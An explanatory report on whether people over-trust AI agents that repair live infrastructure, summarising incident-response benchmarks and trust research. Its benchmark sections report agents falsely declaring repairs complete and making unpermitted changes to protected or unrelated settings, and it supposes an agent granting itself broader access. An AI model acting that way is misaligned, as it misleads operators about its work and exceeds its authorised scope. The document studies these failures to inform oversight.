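# Overconfidence in AI agents that run infrastructure and respond to incidents

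## What does it mean to trust an agent too much in operations work?

Operations work means keeping live computer systems running by monitoring them, changing them, and repairing and recovering them when they break. People have long done this by hand or with scripts that run the same steps every time, but AI agents now do part of it. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, both offer agents that investigate failures on customers' systems and, with permission, make changes to them.

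It is hard to tell whether the people who deploy these agents expect more reliability than they get, partly because few researchers have asked operations staff what they expect, and partly because "too much trust" can mean several things. An ordinary failure is a good starting point for distinguishing these meanings.

### One incident, from alert to recovery

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a live service that someone must resolve. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, give an example. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to free some. Payments slow down, and the checkout page, getting no answer, resends its requests. The extra traffic slows everything further, until response times miss the company's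 target.

A monitoring rule then sends an alert to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour. The engineer tries to diagnose the underlying cause from the system's observability data: metrics such as memory use over time, logs written by the programs, and traces that follow a single request from service to service. Zhao and colleagues define the underlying cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on. Here that is the faulty release, and the slow payments are a symptom.

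Many such services run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across a group of machines and keeps them running in small units called pods. The quick fix is to restart the pod, which empties its memory. Response times improve and the alert may well clear, but the cache starts filling again. Rolling back to the previous release removes the cause. Even then, Zhao and colleagues count the recovery as complete only when response times and the queues of waiting work are back to acceptable levels.

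A repair is a change that restores the service and lasts. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can fix deliberately broken applications, also requires that unrelated data and behaviour survive. Its checks reject shortcuts such as flushing a queue, which clears a backlog by deleting everything in it.

### How an agent enters the work

Operations agents use the same loop as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop step by step. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message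 with no tool call.

By then the tool calls may already have changed the system, so the message is only part of what the agent has produced. The message is also the agent's own account of its work. In Bolin's example, the agent reports that it has added the file the user asked for. In the payment incident, the equivalent would be "I rolled back the release and latency is normal". The basic loop ends at that message whether or not it is true.

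The harm from trusting an agent too much depends largely on which tools the harness offers. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), another test on live systems, has read-only tools for alerts, metrics, logs and traces, and separate tools that restart services, scale them, roll them back or change their configuration. A wrong answer from an assistant with only read-only tools can waste an engineer's time, but an agent with write access can act on the same answer and cause a second fault.

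Until recently, most systems were read-only. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 from the research literature and found that 14 only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could make changes. Commercial products have been gaining write access. The AWS agent gained it on August 25, 2026, according to an engineer's hands-on test, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026). An operator must approve every change. By late November, the agent could also act on outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty, according to AWS's *Document history*.

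Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the manual for its Azure SRE Agent, describes a hypothetical incident. At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on a production service, meaning one that real customers use. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours and is now at 94%, sees no recent release, and recalls that a restart resolved a similar problem in January. It proposes another restart. The engineer presses "Approve", memory use drops to 42%, and the agent marks the incident resolved. Nobody in the scenario learns why memory use was climbing, and the payment example warns about problems that come back after a restart.

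The engineer's click answers an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action. Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes approval from permission, which determines whether the agent's credentials (the digital keys that identify it) let it reach a resource. In review mode, the agent waits for a person's approval before it changes infrastructure, while in autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and autonomous mode for staging, a test copy of the system that customers don't use, but incident response plans run in autonomous mode by default.

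### Overconfidence, overreliance and calibrated trust

Researchers developed the vocabulary for this by studying autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. An engineer who doubts the agent may still approve its action at four in the morning, while another who trusts it may check its work because the company requires it.

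Overconfidence in an agent is the belief that it will succeed more often, or on more kinds of task, than it does. It differs from overreliance, which is accepting the agent's output or action when one should have checked or refused it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as usually unintentional, the result of mistaken expectations about the system. The goal is calibrated trust, where expectations match the agent's measured reliability on each kind of task.

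Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. Whether a given case counts as misuse depends on the definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, ask which choice would have maximised gains or minimised losses. Suppose a harmless restart works 99 times in 100 and an engineer approves it the one time it fails. That is over-reliance under the 2026 definition, but under Dzindolet and colleagues' test it can be a sensible decision that turned out badly. Their test suits operations better, since every check uses up minutes while the service is down.

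*From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives two measures of reliance: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are needed because someone who approves everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

### A gap of 31 points

Suppose an engineer gives an agent 100 incidents, expecting it to find the right cause in 96 and make a repair that holds in 95. It finds the right cause in 96, but 64 of the repairs hold. The engineer's overconfidence is zero for diagnosis and 95 − 64 = 31 percentage points for repair. The expectations and the diagnosis figure are invented, but the 64 is close to the best pass rate in Fu and colleagues' test, 64.3%.

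If we average the two tasks into a single "trust score", the engineer expected 95.5% success and got 80%, a gap of 15.5 points. That is half the gap on the task where the engineer was overconfident, and it wrongly attributes part of the problem to diagnosis. It also suggests the wrong remedy, because telling this engineer to trust the agent less on everything would distort an accurate belief about diagnosis. The score lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that tracks each function of a system separately. The split between the tasks is also realistic. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark, R2Act, in which between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid recovery action.

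Overconfidence leads to overreliance when it makes the engineer skip worthwhile checks. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always catches a failed repair. It is worthwhile when the chance of failure multiplied by the work an unnoticed failure would cause comes to more than ten minutes. If the engineer believes that 5% of repairs fail, they will check only where an unnoticed failure would cause more than three hours and 20 minutes of work. At the true rate of 36%, checking is worthwhile from roughly half an hour upwards, so the engineer will wrongly skip the check for every failure between those two thresholds.

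Trust also has to change as an agent's abilities change, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. A team that used the AWS agent before August 2026 may have months of experience with its investigations, but that experience provides no direct evidence about its repairs.

### Three beliefs that can each be wrong

The example concerns only the belief that the agent will succeed. People who give an agent write access usually hold two other beliefs, often without stating them.

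Trusting an agent too much can mean assuming that it will stay within its task. An agent might roll back a payment release correctly but also grant itself broader access to other services. This would still count towards its success rate because the service recovers. Granting itself that access is overreach, an action beyond what the assigned task required or authorised. Fu and colleagues fail any repair that goes outside its permitted scope.

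The other belief is that someone will catch a mistake in time or can undo it. This belief concerns blast radius, which is how much damage a wrong action can do and how much of it anyone can reverse. It is largely about the company's own systems, and a team can hold it for years without testing it. A team that says "We can always restore from backup" is assuming that the backup, a separate copy of the data, exists, works and is out of the agent's reach. Even a good backup made at midnight won't include the next morning's orders.

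Some engineers want agents to answer alerts first and page a human only when the agent is stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but worries that humans will be brought in too late during a complex incident. The agent could keep trying repairs and make things worse, leaving humans to deal with both the original fault and the agent's changes. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but it shows that an engineer could know the agent's success rate precisely and still badly misjudge how much harm a failure would do.

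### Why operations differs from writing code

Many engineers first use agents for coding, where mistakes are easier to catch and undo than in operations. A coding agent typically edits files in a working copy. Tests and a reviewer can catch a bad edit before it reaches customers, and version control keeps the old text. But a restart or a configuration change on a production system takes effect at once.

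The agent also shares the system with customers, colleagues and automatic controllers, who use or alter it while the agent works. Zhao and colleagues point out that the agent's actions also change the evidence that later decisions depend on. For example, restarting the payment pod erases the contents of its memory, which might have revealed the runaway cache.

Some changes also can't be undone. An engineer can reverse a configuration setting but not a payment, and can restore deleted records only if a copy exists. Both vendors seem to take this seriously. Microsoft blocks its agent from running delete commands. Takayama reports from the documentation that the AWS agent will not delete resources even when the operator has approved the deletion.

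Whether an agent can do operations work as well as coding depends more on its credentials than on which product it is. A coding agent that can use a production password can do operations work, even if nobody meant it to. The owner could learn little about that risk from the agent's record on code.

### Distrust has a price too

Trusting automation too little also causes problems. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit. Dzindolet and colleagues report an experiment in which 67% of students ignored an automated aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right.

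Those percentages come from students and quiz teams, so they shouldn't be applied to on-call engineers. The same kind of harm does occur in operations, because customers keep abandoning their orders while an engineer searches by hand for a cause that the agent could have found sooner. The engineer with the 31-point gap might discover the failed repairs and revoke all of the agent's access. In every 100 incidents, that would prevent 36 bad repairs but also lose 96 good diagnoses.

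## How reliably do current agents resolve incidents?

Most measurements of how often agents resolve incidents come from benchmarks, in which researchers break a running system and check whether an agent can fix it. Three benchmarks from 2026 let agents both investigate and change live systems. The best results on the three were 78.5%, 64.3% and 41.3 points out of 100, but the tests differ too much to rank the agents by these numbers.

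*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets 90 problems on a Kubernetes cluster. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, a common name for operations work.) The agent gets one problem at a time, submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. Most problems have a single fault, but some combine several. Fu and colleagues set 20 tasks on a chat service similar to Slack, an online-shop platform and a business-management system. Twelve of these tasks have more than one fault. *SRE-Marathon* keeps breaking the same application for an hour.

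| Test | Date | What the agent faces | Models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | May 2026 | 90 problems, one at a time, 30 minutes each | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | 72.6% for diagnosis, 78.5% for repair |
| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | October 2026 | 20 tasks, one at a time, an hour each; 3,000 trials in all | Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64.3% of repairs passed |
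| *SRE-Marathon* | September 2026 | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 points out of 100 |

The two SREGym figures come from different agents, so quoting them together overstates how well any one agent in the test performed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed 72.6% of incidents correctly, while Stratus, which researchers built for operations work, repaired 78.5%. Claude Code also had the highest rate of doing both in the same run, at 60.7%.

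Those figures also come from runs without background noise, meaning brief, low-impact disturbances unrelated to the fault. When Clark and colleagues added two such disturbances every five minutes, Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and its rate for doing both fell from 60.7% to 53.7%. The agents tended to investigate the first plausible anomaly. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating. Production systems are noisy too, so the lower figures are a better guide to how agents would perform in them.

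Agents also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. On 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, Stratus diagnosed and repaired 63.7%, Claude Code 60.8% and Codex 57.8%. On 13 problems of new kinds, those rates fell to 17.9%, 28.2% and 15.4%. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to read data. Stratus and Claude Code each tried this problem three times, and every time they blamed the application's code without proposing to check the disk. Other new problems were metastable failures, in which a brief surge makes requests time out, programs resend them, and the resent requests keep the system overloaded after the surge has passed. No agent found both of the conditions that combined to cause a metastable failure.

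Thirteen problems are too few for firm conclusions. Claude Code did better on them with noise (48.7%) than without it (28.2%), probably by chance. But the drop is large for all three agents, so a team that has watched an agent fix fifty ordinary misconfigurations still has little basis for trusting it with a failing disk.

The 64.3% should also be treated with some caution. It is the best result from 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, each run three times per task, so it probably owes something to luck. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, had a pass rate of 59% when Fu and colleagues pooled all its settings. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 43% to 74%.

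### What counts as a repair

A service can look healthy just after a bad repair, so an agent's measured success rate depends heavily on what researchers check. Clark and colleagues point out that a script that only restarts pods could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench, because the restarts clear the alert but leave the fault in place. SREGym therefore checks both that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy again.

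Fu and colleagues count a run as a success only if it passes two checks, which they call gates. The outcome gate tests whether the service has recovered. After the agent stops, fresh traffic runs for three minutes, and response times, error rates and the share of successful requests must stay within limits taken from the healthy system. The safety gate tests whether the repair will last and whether it did any damage. The benchmark restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair is still in place, that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

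The difference between the gates is large. In 2,129 of the 3,000 runs, or 71%, the service recovered well enough to pass the outcome gate. But 990 of those runs failed the safety gate, which leaves 1,139 successes, or 38%. An engineer who watched only the service's dashboards for those three minutes would have put the agents' success rate at nearly twice its true level. (The paper's totals don't fully agree. These results leave 1,861 failures, while its breakdown of failures covers 1,948, so the counts are approximate.)

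The safety gate may be too strict for judging whether an agent is at fault, because Fu and colleagues hide the checks from the agents and keep the instructions short. An agent may therefore break a limit that a company's own engineers would know about. But that doesn't make the repairs any better. Agents in real companies often lack such unwritten knowledge too, and a setting that disappears at the next restart is a problem whether or not anyone warned the agent.

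### Between the right cause and a working repair

Engineers can often judge an agent's diagnosis before they let it act. A correct diagnosis makes a correct repair more likely but falls well short of guaranteeing one. In Clark and colleagues' runs, agents repaired between 68% and 89% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. They repaired between 22% and 62% of those they had diagnosed wrongly.

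Agents repaired services after a wrong diagnosis in two ways. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to the usual remedy and fixed the service without understanding the fault. Sometimes it saw that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. In runs without noise, Stratus made an average of 3.82 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when it was right, and in production each failed attempt is another change to a live system.

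The results are worse when a model can't try again. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2Act, a benchmark built from logs, metrics and system states recorded during 302 incidents in a demonstration shop. Language models had to name the cause of each incident and choose a recovery plan, but couldn't see what their plans did. Among models that also received retrieved reference material, 39.5% to 62.0% of recovery actions were invalid after a correct diagnosis.

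In one incident, a fault in DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address, stops the shop's cart service from finding the services it needs. A model may correctly report "DNS fault, cart service" but then propose restarting the service, which doesn't remove the faulty DNS rule. The valid action is to repair the name lookup. Most of the errors involved DNS, web requests or memory, where the right action depends on details beyond the name of the broken service.

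In R2Act, a diagnosis counts as correct if it identifies the right service and type of fault, which is less than an engineer would want to know before acting. As a control, Qi and colleagues gave a fixed rule the correct service and fault type every time, and it chose a valid action in only 59.9% of cases. Part of the gap therefore comes from information missing from those two labels, so R2Act's range shouldn't be read as the failure rate of an agent working on a live system. In Clark and colleagues' live tests, agents failed to repair between 11% and 32% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly, but the faults, models and checks also differed from R2Act's.

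*SRE-Marathon* tests live agents and finds the same problem. For most methods, more than half of the actions targeted a service that was actually broken, but the remedy was usually wrong. One agent, using the common ReAct design of alternating between reasoning and tool calls, made 46 changes, 44 of which targeted faults it never repaired. An engineer who checks only whether the agent is working on the right service would have approved most of those changes.

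### Agents often stop at the wrong time

Fu and colleagues recorded every action their agents took and compared each run with a reference solution. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records (55%), the agent carried out every action in that solution, but 672 of those runs (41%) still failed.

About half of those 672 failures happened because the agent declared success before the service had recovered. In some runs the repair only needed more time, because a restart was still under way or a queue was still draining. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records or a backlog, that the agent also needed to clean up. In the payment incident from the previous section, an agent making this mistake would roll back the faulty release and announce success while thousands of customers' payments were still waiting in a queue.

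Nearly all the other failures came from the agent's own changes. In 145 runs, an agent moved a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another. In 38, an agent corrected the size of a database connection pool and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Telling agents to take longer won't necessarily help. Agents that made no further changes after completing the reference solution passed 69.6% of the time, while those that kept making changes passed 53.0% of the time. On eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action also did better than agents that took five minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test the repair under load and otherwise leave it alone.

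Incomplete repairs are harder to excuse because agents had time to look for more faults. On the twelve tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 runs. They declared 549 of those repairs complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Agents typically took their first correct action 3.3 minutes into the hour they had. They seem to have found one real fault, fixed it and stopped looking.

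In a small side experiment, Fu and colleagues set up a database fault that returned about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent tested the database by writing to it, the write succeeded in the brief gap before the fault came back, and the agent wrongly reported that it had resolved the fault. Many tired engineers would also accept a single successful check. In the other six runs, the agent correctly reported that the problem remained. On the ordinary version of the task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly all 17 times. Fu and colleagues ran the experiment to test their grading and used only one agent configuration, so 11 in 17 isn't a general rate of false reports.

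Fu and colleagues also found that agents had made unpermitted changes in 448 failed runs, nearly a quarter of all failures. They could identify the changed setting in 439 of these runs. In 261, the agent had changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault, and in 51 it had changed protected settings on the database server. In the rest, it had changed a neighbouring setting or pushed the right setting past its limit. Unpermitted changes were the main cause of about 9% of GPT-6 Astra's failures. For Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and two other models, the share was 25% to 31%.

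More reasoning did little to improve the results. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty range for that 4.6-point gain runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8. Muse Spark 1.3, which has six settings, was the clear exception, improving from 23% to 42%. An operator who raises the setting and therefore checks the agent's work less may well end up worse off.

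### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* tests whether agents can keep up when incidents overlap. About 60 faults arrive at an increasing rate over an hour, followed by 30 minutes with no new faults. On average, around six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. The agent receives only a growing list of alerts and has to work out which belong together. The benchmark calls the agent every two minutes and gives it 110 seconds to work each time.

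The score gives credit for three steps. For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent links at least one of its alerts to the right incident, *b* is 1 if it names the responsible service and the faulty component, and *c* is 1 if it repairs the fault. Otherwise each is 0. The score for a run is then:

**Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3**

Here *d* is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a repair earns nothing unless the agent has completed the earlier steps.

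Suppose a run has four faults. The agent completes all three steps for one fault, which earns 1. For another, it groups the alerts correctly but names the wrong component, which earns 1/3. It misses the other two, which earn 0. The average is (1 + 1/3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1/3, so the score is 33.3. Attempting one forbidden action would halve the score to 16.7, even if the system blocked the action.

A score of 41.3 therefore doesn't mean that the agent resolved 41% of the incidents. The winning method, Keep-agent, uses fixed rules to group alerts and calls a language model once per turn for a diagnosis and a repair plan. It completed all three steps for one fault with Kimi K2.5 and for two with GPT-5.6 Luna. No other method completed all three for any fault. Another agent, ORBIT, scored 25.6 just by grouping alerts and made no repairs.

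A script with no language model came second. It groups alerts by the service they name, looks up the alert type in a fixed table, and then restarts the service, rolls it back or adds copies of it. It scored 33.5 and had the highest repair rate of any method, at only 2.4%. With Kimi K2.5, four agent methods left users with between 24% and 51% more failed or slow requests than a run in which nobody did anything. The same four methods reduced the number of failed or slow requests when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

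These results are poor, but they come from a stress test that, according to its designers, isn't meant to reproduce a typical hour in production. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, and repairs count only if they take effect before then. Even the fastest method took a median of nearly seven minutes for the repairs it completed, so some faults were gone before an agent had a realistic chance to fix them. The two models were chosen for their price, and neither is among the strongest available. The test has no human baseline, so nobody knows how an experienced on-call team would score.

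Some shorter runs suggest that an agent repairs a smaller share of faults when more are active at once. When the ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 faced five faults that stayed active until the end, it repaired 50% of them. With ten faults it repaired 18.3%, and in the full test 0.6%. Its ability to group alerts fell much less, from 80% to 69%. The runs also differed in other ways, including how long the agent had to fix each fault, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop. But a company that tests an agent on one incident at a time will learn little about how it handles many at once.

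### How human administrators compare

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) compares automated systems with human database administrators. Its 106 scenarios run on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with programs reading and writing data while the agent works. A safe pass means restoring the database or removing the fault without breaking a safety constraint. The human administrators achieved this in 93.4% of scenarios, and the best automated system in 17.9%.

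Overall, the eight automated systems diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7% of runs, fixed it in 19.6%, and fixed it safely in 12.4%. They fixed it safely in 19.6% of runs on easy scenarios and 7.6% on hard ones.

Database administrators are specialists, and a generalist on-call engineer might have a considerably lower success rate than the administrators' 93.4%. The agents also ran on older models. Two of the eight systems used GPT-5.5, and all the results predate GPT-6. But a newer system would have to succeed more than five times as often as the best one tested to match the administrators. *DiagDBench* (2026), a November benchmark with 454 test cases that experts annotated, also reports persistent limitations in database agents.

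These results differ sharply from those on SREGym, where agents diagnosed and repaired up to 60.7% of incidents. Differences in the tasks and safety requirements probably explain much of the gap. Based on these results, an engineer might reasonably let an agent fix a misconfigured web service but not let it work on the database.

### Why an average is not the same as reliability

If an agent resolves 64% of incidents and each outcome is independent, the chance that it resolves five in a row is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. A team with one incident each working day would get through about one week in nine without a failure. Even an agent that resolved 90% of incidents would get through only 59% of weeks without one.

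Success rates vary with the kind of incident, which an average doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra attempted each of Fu and colleagues' tasks 15 times. It passed three tasks every time and never passed four others. If it had a 59% chance of passing every task, it would pass the same task five times in a row 7% of the time. The actual rate, averaged over the tasks, is 33%. This variation makes the agent more useful to an engineer who knows which kind of incident they are facing, but it also makes it more dangerous to assume that past successes carry over to the next incident.

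Which tasks an agent passes also varies by model. On one task, where new records and background jobs fail, GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed none. On another, where sending messages becomes very slow and then storage slows too, Opus 5.5 passed 87% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed none. Their overall averages are only five points apart, so a team that switched from one to the other based on those averages could lose abilities it relied on without noticing.

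*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring such properties separately from the success rate. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

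Two agents can each resolve 60% of incidents but differ in consistency. If one always resolves six kinds of incident out of ten and never resolves the other four, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60% chance on every kind, its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A team could safely give the first agent the six kinds it handles and leave the other four to people, but with the second agent, people would have to check every repair. Applying the formula to GPT-6 Astra's results in Incident-Arena gives a consistency of about 0.56, although those attempts mix five reasoning settings.

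Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks came from a general-assistant benchmark and a customer-service simulation, so the results are only indirect evidence about operations. Consistency remained low across all the models, even though newer ones succeeded more often. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

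They also measured predictability, which is whether people can tell from an agent's stated confidence when it will fail. Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An engineer needs both, because an agent that reports 70% confidence on every incident and resolves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the engineer decide which repairs to check.

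Recent models were much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. If the same is true in operations, an agent's reported confidence may indicate roughly how many of its repairs will fail but not reliably which ones. The 549 incomplete repairs that agents declared complete suggest that their final messages don't reliably identify failed repairs either.

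### The newest models

None of these five repair tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model, all of which came out in autumn 2026. Incident-Arena includes no Gemini models at all. Engineers who use the newest models in production therefore rely on results from older ones or on their own experience.

ITBench-AA, a more frequently updated leaderboard, tests only diagnosis, with models looking for the cause of a failure in recorded evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026), the independent testing firm that runs it, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at the launch in May. The firm now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first, with 56.2%. The newer GPT-6 Astra isn't among the top three. The score penalises models that name extra causes alongside the right one, which an engineer would lose time ruling out.

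The newest models may well be better at repairs, but the size of the improvement is hard to guess. In Fu and colleagues' test, the pass rate rose from 36% with Claude Opus 5 to 54% with its successor, Opus 5.5, but only from 37% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Sol.

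## Do people in fact overestimate these agents?

We found no study that directly measures whether operations staff overestimate agents. Such a study would ask staff how likely an agent is to succeed at specific tasks, let the agent attempt them, and compare the forecasts with the results. The closest we found is a study in which six on-call engineers assessed a diagnostic assistant. They trusted some parts of its work and doubted others, which is evidence against uniform overconfidence. The rest of the evidence is less direct. It comes from studies of programmers, students and paid online participants, and from surveys about attitudes.

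### A direct test

Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Fu and colleagues, for example, recorded 15 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at each of their 20 repair tasks. An engineer could read a task's description and a list of the agent's tools and permissions, then estimate how many of the 15 attempts passed.

The engineer should separately estimate the agent's success at finding the cause, making a lasting repair and staying within the permitted changes. They should also say whether they would let the agent act without review, because reliance depends on more than trust.

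Researchers should compare forecasts with results separately for each kind of incident, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent repairs 90% of misconfigurations and 20% of disk faults, and an engineer forecasts 55% for both. If the two are equally common, the engineer's average error is zero, even though they underestimate the agent by 35 points on misconfigurations and overestimate it by 35 points on disk faults.

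Forecasters may also be careless or want to appear sceptical, so it would help to pay them for accuracy. A common rule deducts (*f* − *y*)² from the payment, where *f* is the forecast as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Someone who believes the chance of success is 70% expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 by forecasting 100%, so they expect to earn more by reporting what they believe.

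Twenty tasks would be enough to show whether people overestimate an agent on those tasks, but not on incidents in general. Benchmark tasks may also be harder than a company's usual incidents, so an engineer who says "it works 80% of the time" could be right about their own systems even if the agent does worse on the benchmark. The researcher would therefore need to ask about particular tasks, models and permissions.

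### Six on-call engineers and a diagnostic assistant

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) comes closest to this test. The ARGUS assistant uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate Kubernetes alerts, then posts a report in the engineers' incident chat channel. It can read metrics, logs and cluster state, but its credentials don't let it change anything. Each report gives a cause, the evidence for it, recommended fixes and a confidence label.

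The researchers injected ten faults into a test cluster, and ARGUS named the right cause every time. Three of the faults set off the same alert, which warns that a service has fewer running copies than it should. Their causes were a program version that didn't exist, a health check that always failed, and a mistyped command. ARGUS told them apart by reading the service's configuration and recent events.

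Ten correct diagnoses out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each fault was run only once, and most were configuration errors. An agent that correctly diagnoses 74% of such faults would have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

Two raters then scored the reports for correctness, evidence and whether an engineer could carry out the fixes as written. Eight diagnoses fully met the correctness standard and two partly met it. Seven sets of fixes fully met their standard, one partly met it and two failed. One of the failed sets included an instruction to look up a program in Amazon's registry, although the program came from Docker Hub, another registry.

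The raters agreed on 25 of the 30 scores. A practising on-call engineer settled the other five and also lowered four scores where both raters had given full marks. (The paper's text gives four, but its table of scores marks five.) One of the lowered scores was for a fix that told engineers to check the connection to Vault, a password store, although nothing in the evidence concerned Vault. This is a small sign that a plausible fix looks better to people who don't have to carry it out, though the raters weren't making forecasts.

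The researchers also interviewed six on-call engineers at the company they worked with. One handled about 30 incidents a month, while another saw only the aftermath. All six used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned its recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". None proposed full autonomy. They wanted to see a run of correct output before giving ARGUS more power, and would start with a short list of approved commands.

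These engineers were not overconfident about everything, since they trusted the diagnoses, which scored better, more than the fixes. Their greater trust in the diagnoses also fits the gap between diagnosis and repair in several of the benchmarks.

But the engineers may still have trusted the diagnoses too much. The interviewers didn't ask for a number, so "trust" could mean expecting 80% of diagnoses to be right or 99%. They also showed the engineers reports from the ten test faults, and every report named the right cause. Agents did worse on Clark and colleagues' broader set of problems, especially on unfamiliar kinds of failure. The engineers were also judging a tool their own company had built, which may have made them more lenient, although they criticised it freely.

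One of them described a real incident that shows how people can trust a correct report too much. ARGUS correctly reported that the cluster couldn't download a program, but the underlying cause was a clean-up rule on AWS that had deleted it. ARGUS had no access to AWS, and its report didn't mention this. The reports do list failed tool calls, such as four requests for data about a machine, which the cluster refused. But they don't list sources that ARGUS was never connected to, so an engineer may not realise how much it couldn't check.

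The engineers disagreed about the confidence label. In a prototype, the model rated its own confidence, but its ratings varied between runs of the same fault, so the researchers replaced them with a fixed rule. The rule uses the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of kinds of reference material, such as records of similar past incidents, that matched the alert. The label is "Very High" if every call succeeds and at least two kinds match.

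Two engineers found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. Those three wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right, but the rule for assigning the label measures whether the tools worked. One engineer worried that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". The published results give that worry some support. Seven of the ten reports qualify as "Very High", including all three whose diagnosis or fixes lost marks. The three reports that qualify only as "High" got full marks for both diagnosis and fixes. Ten reports are too few to show that the label usually misleads.

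### What programmers believed about their own speed

The best-known evidence that people overestimate AI tools comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers chose tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted a speedup. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown.

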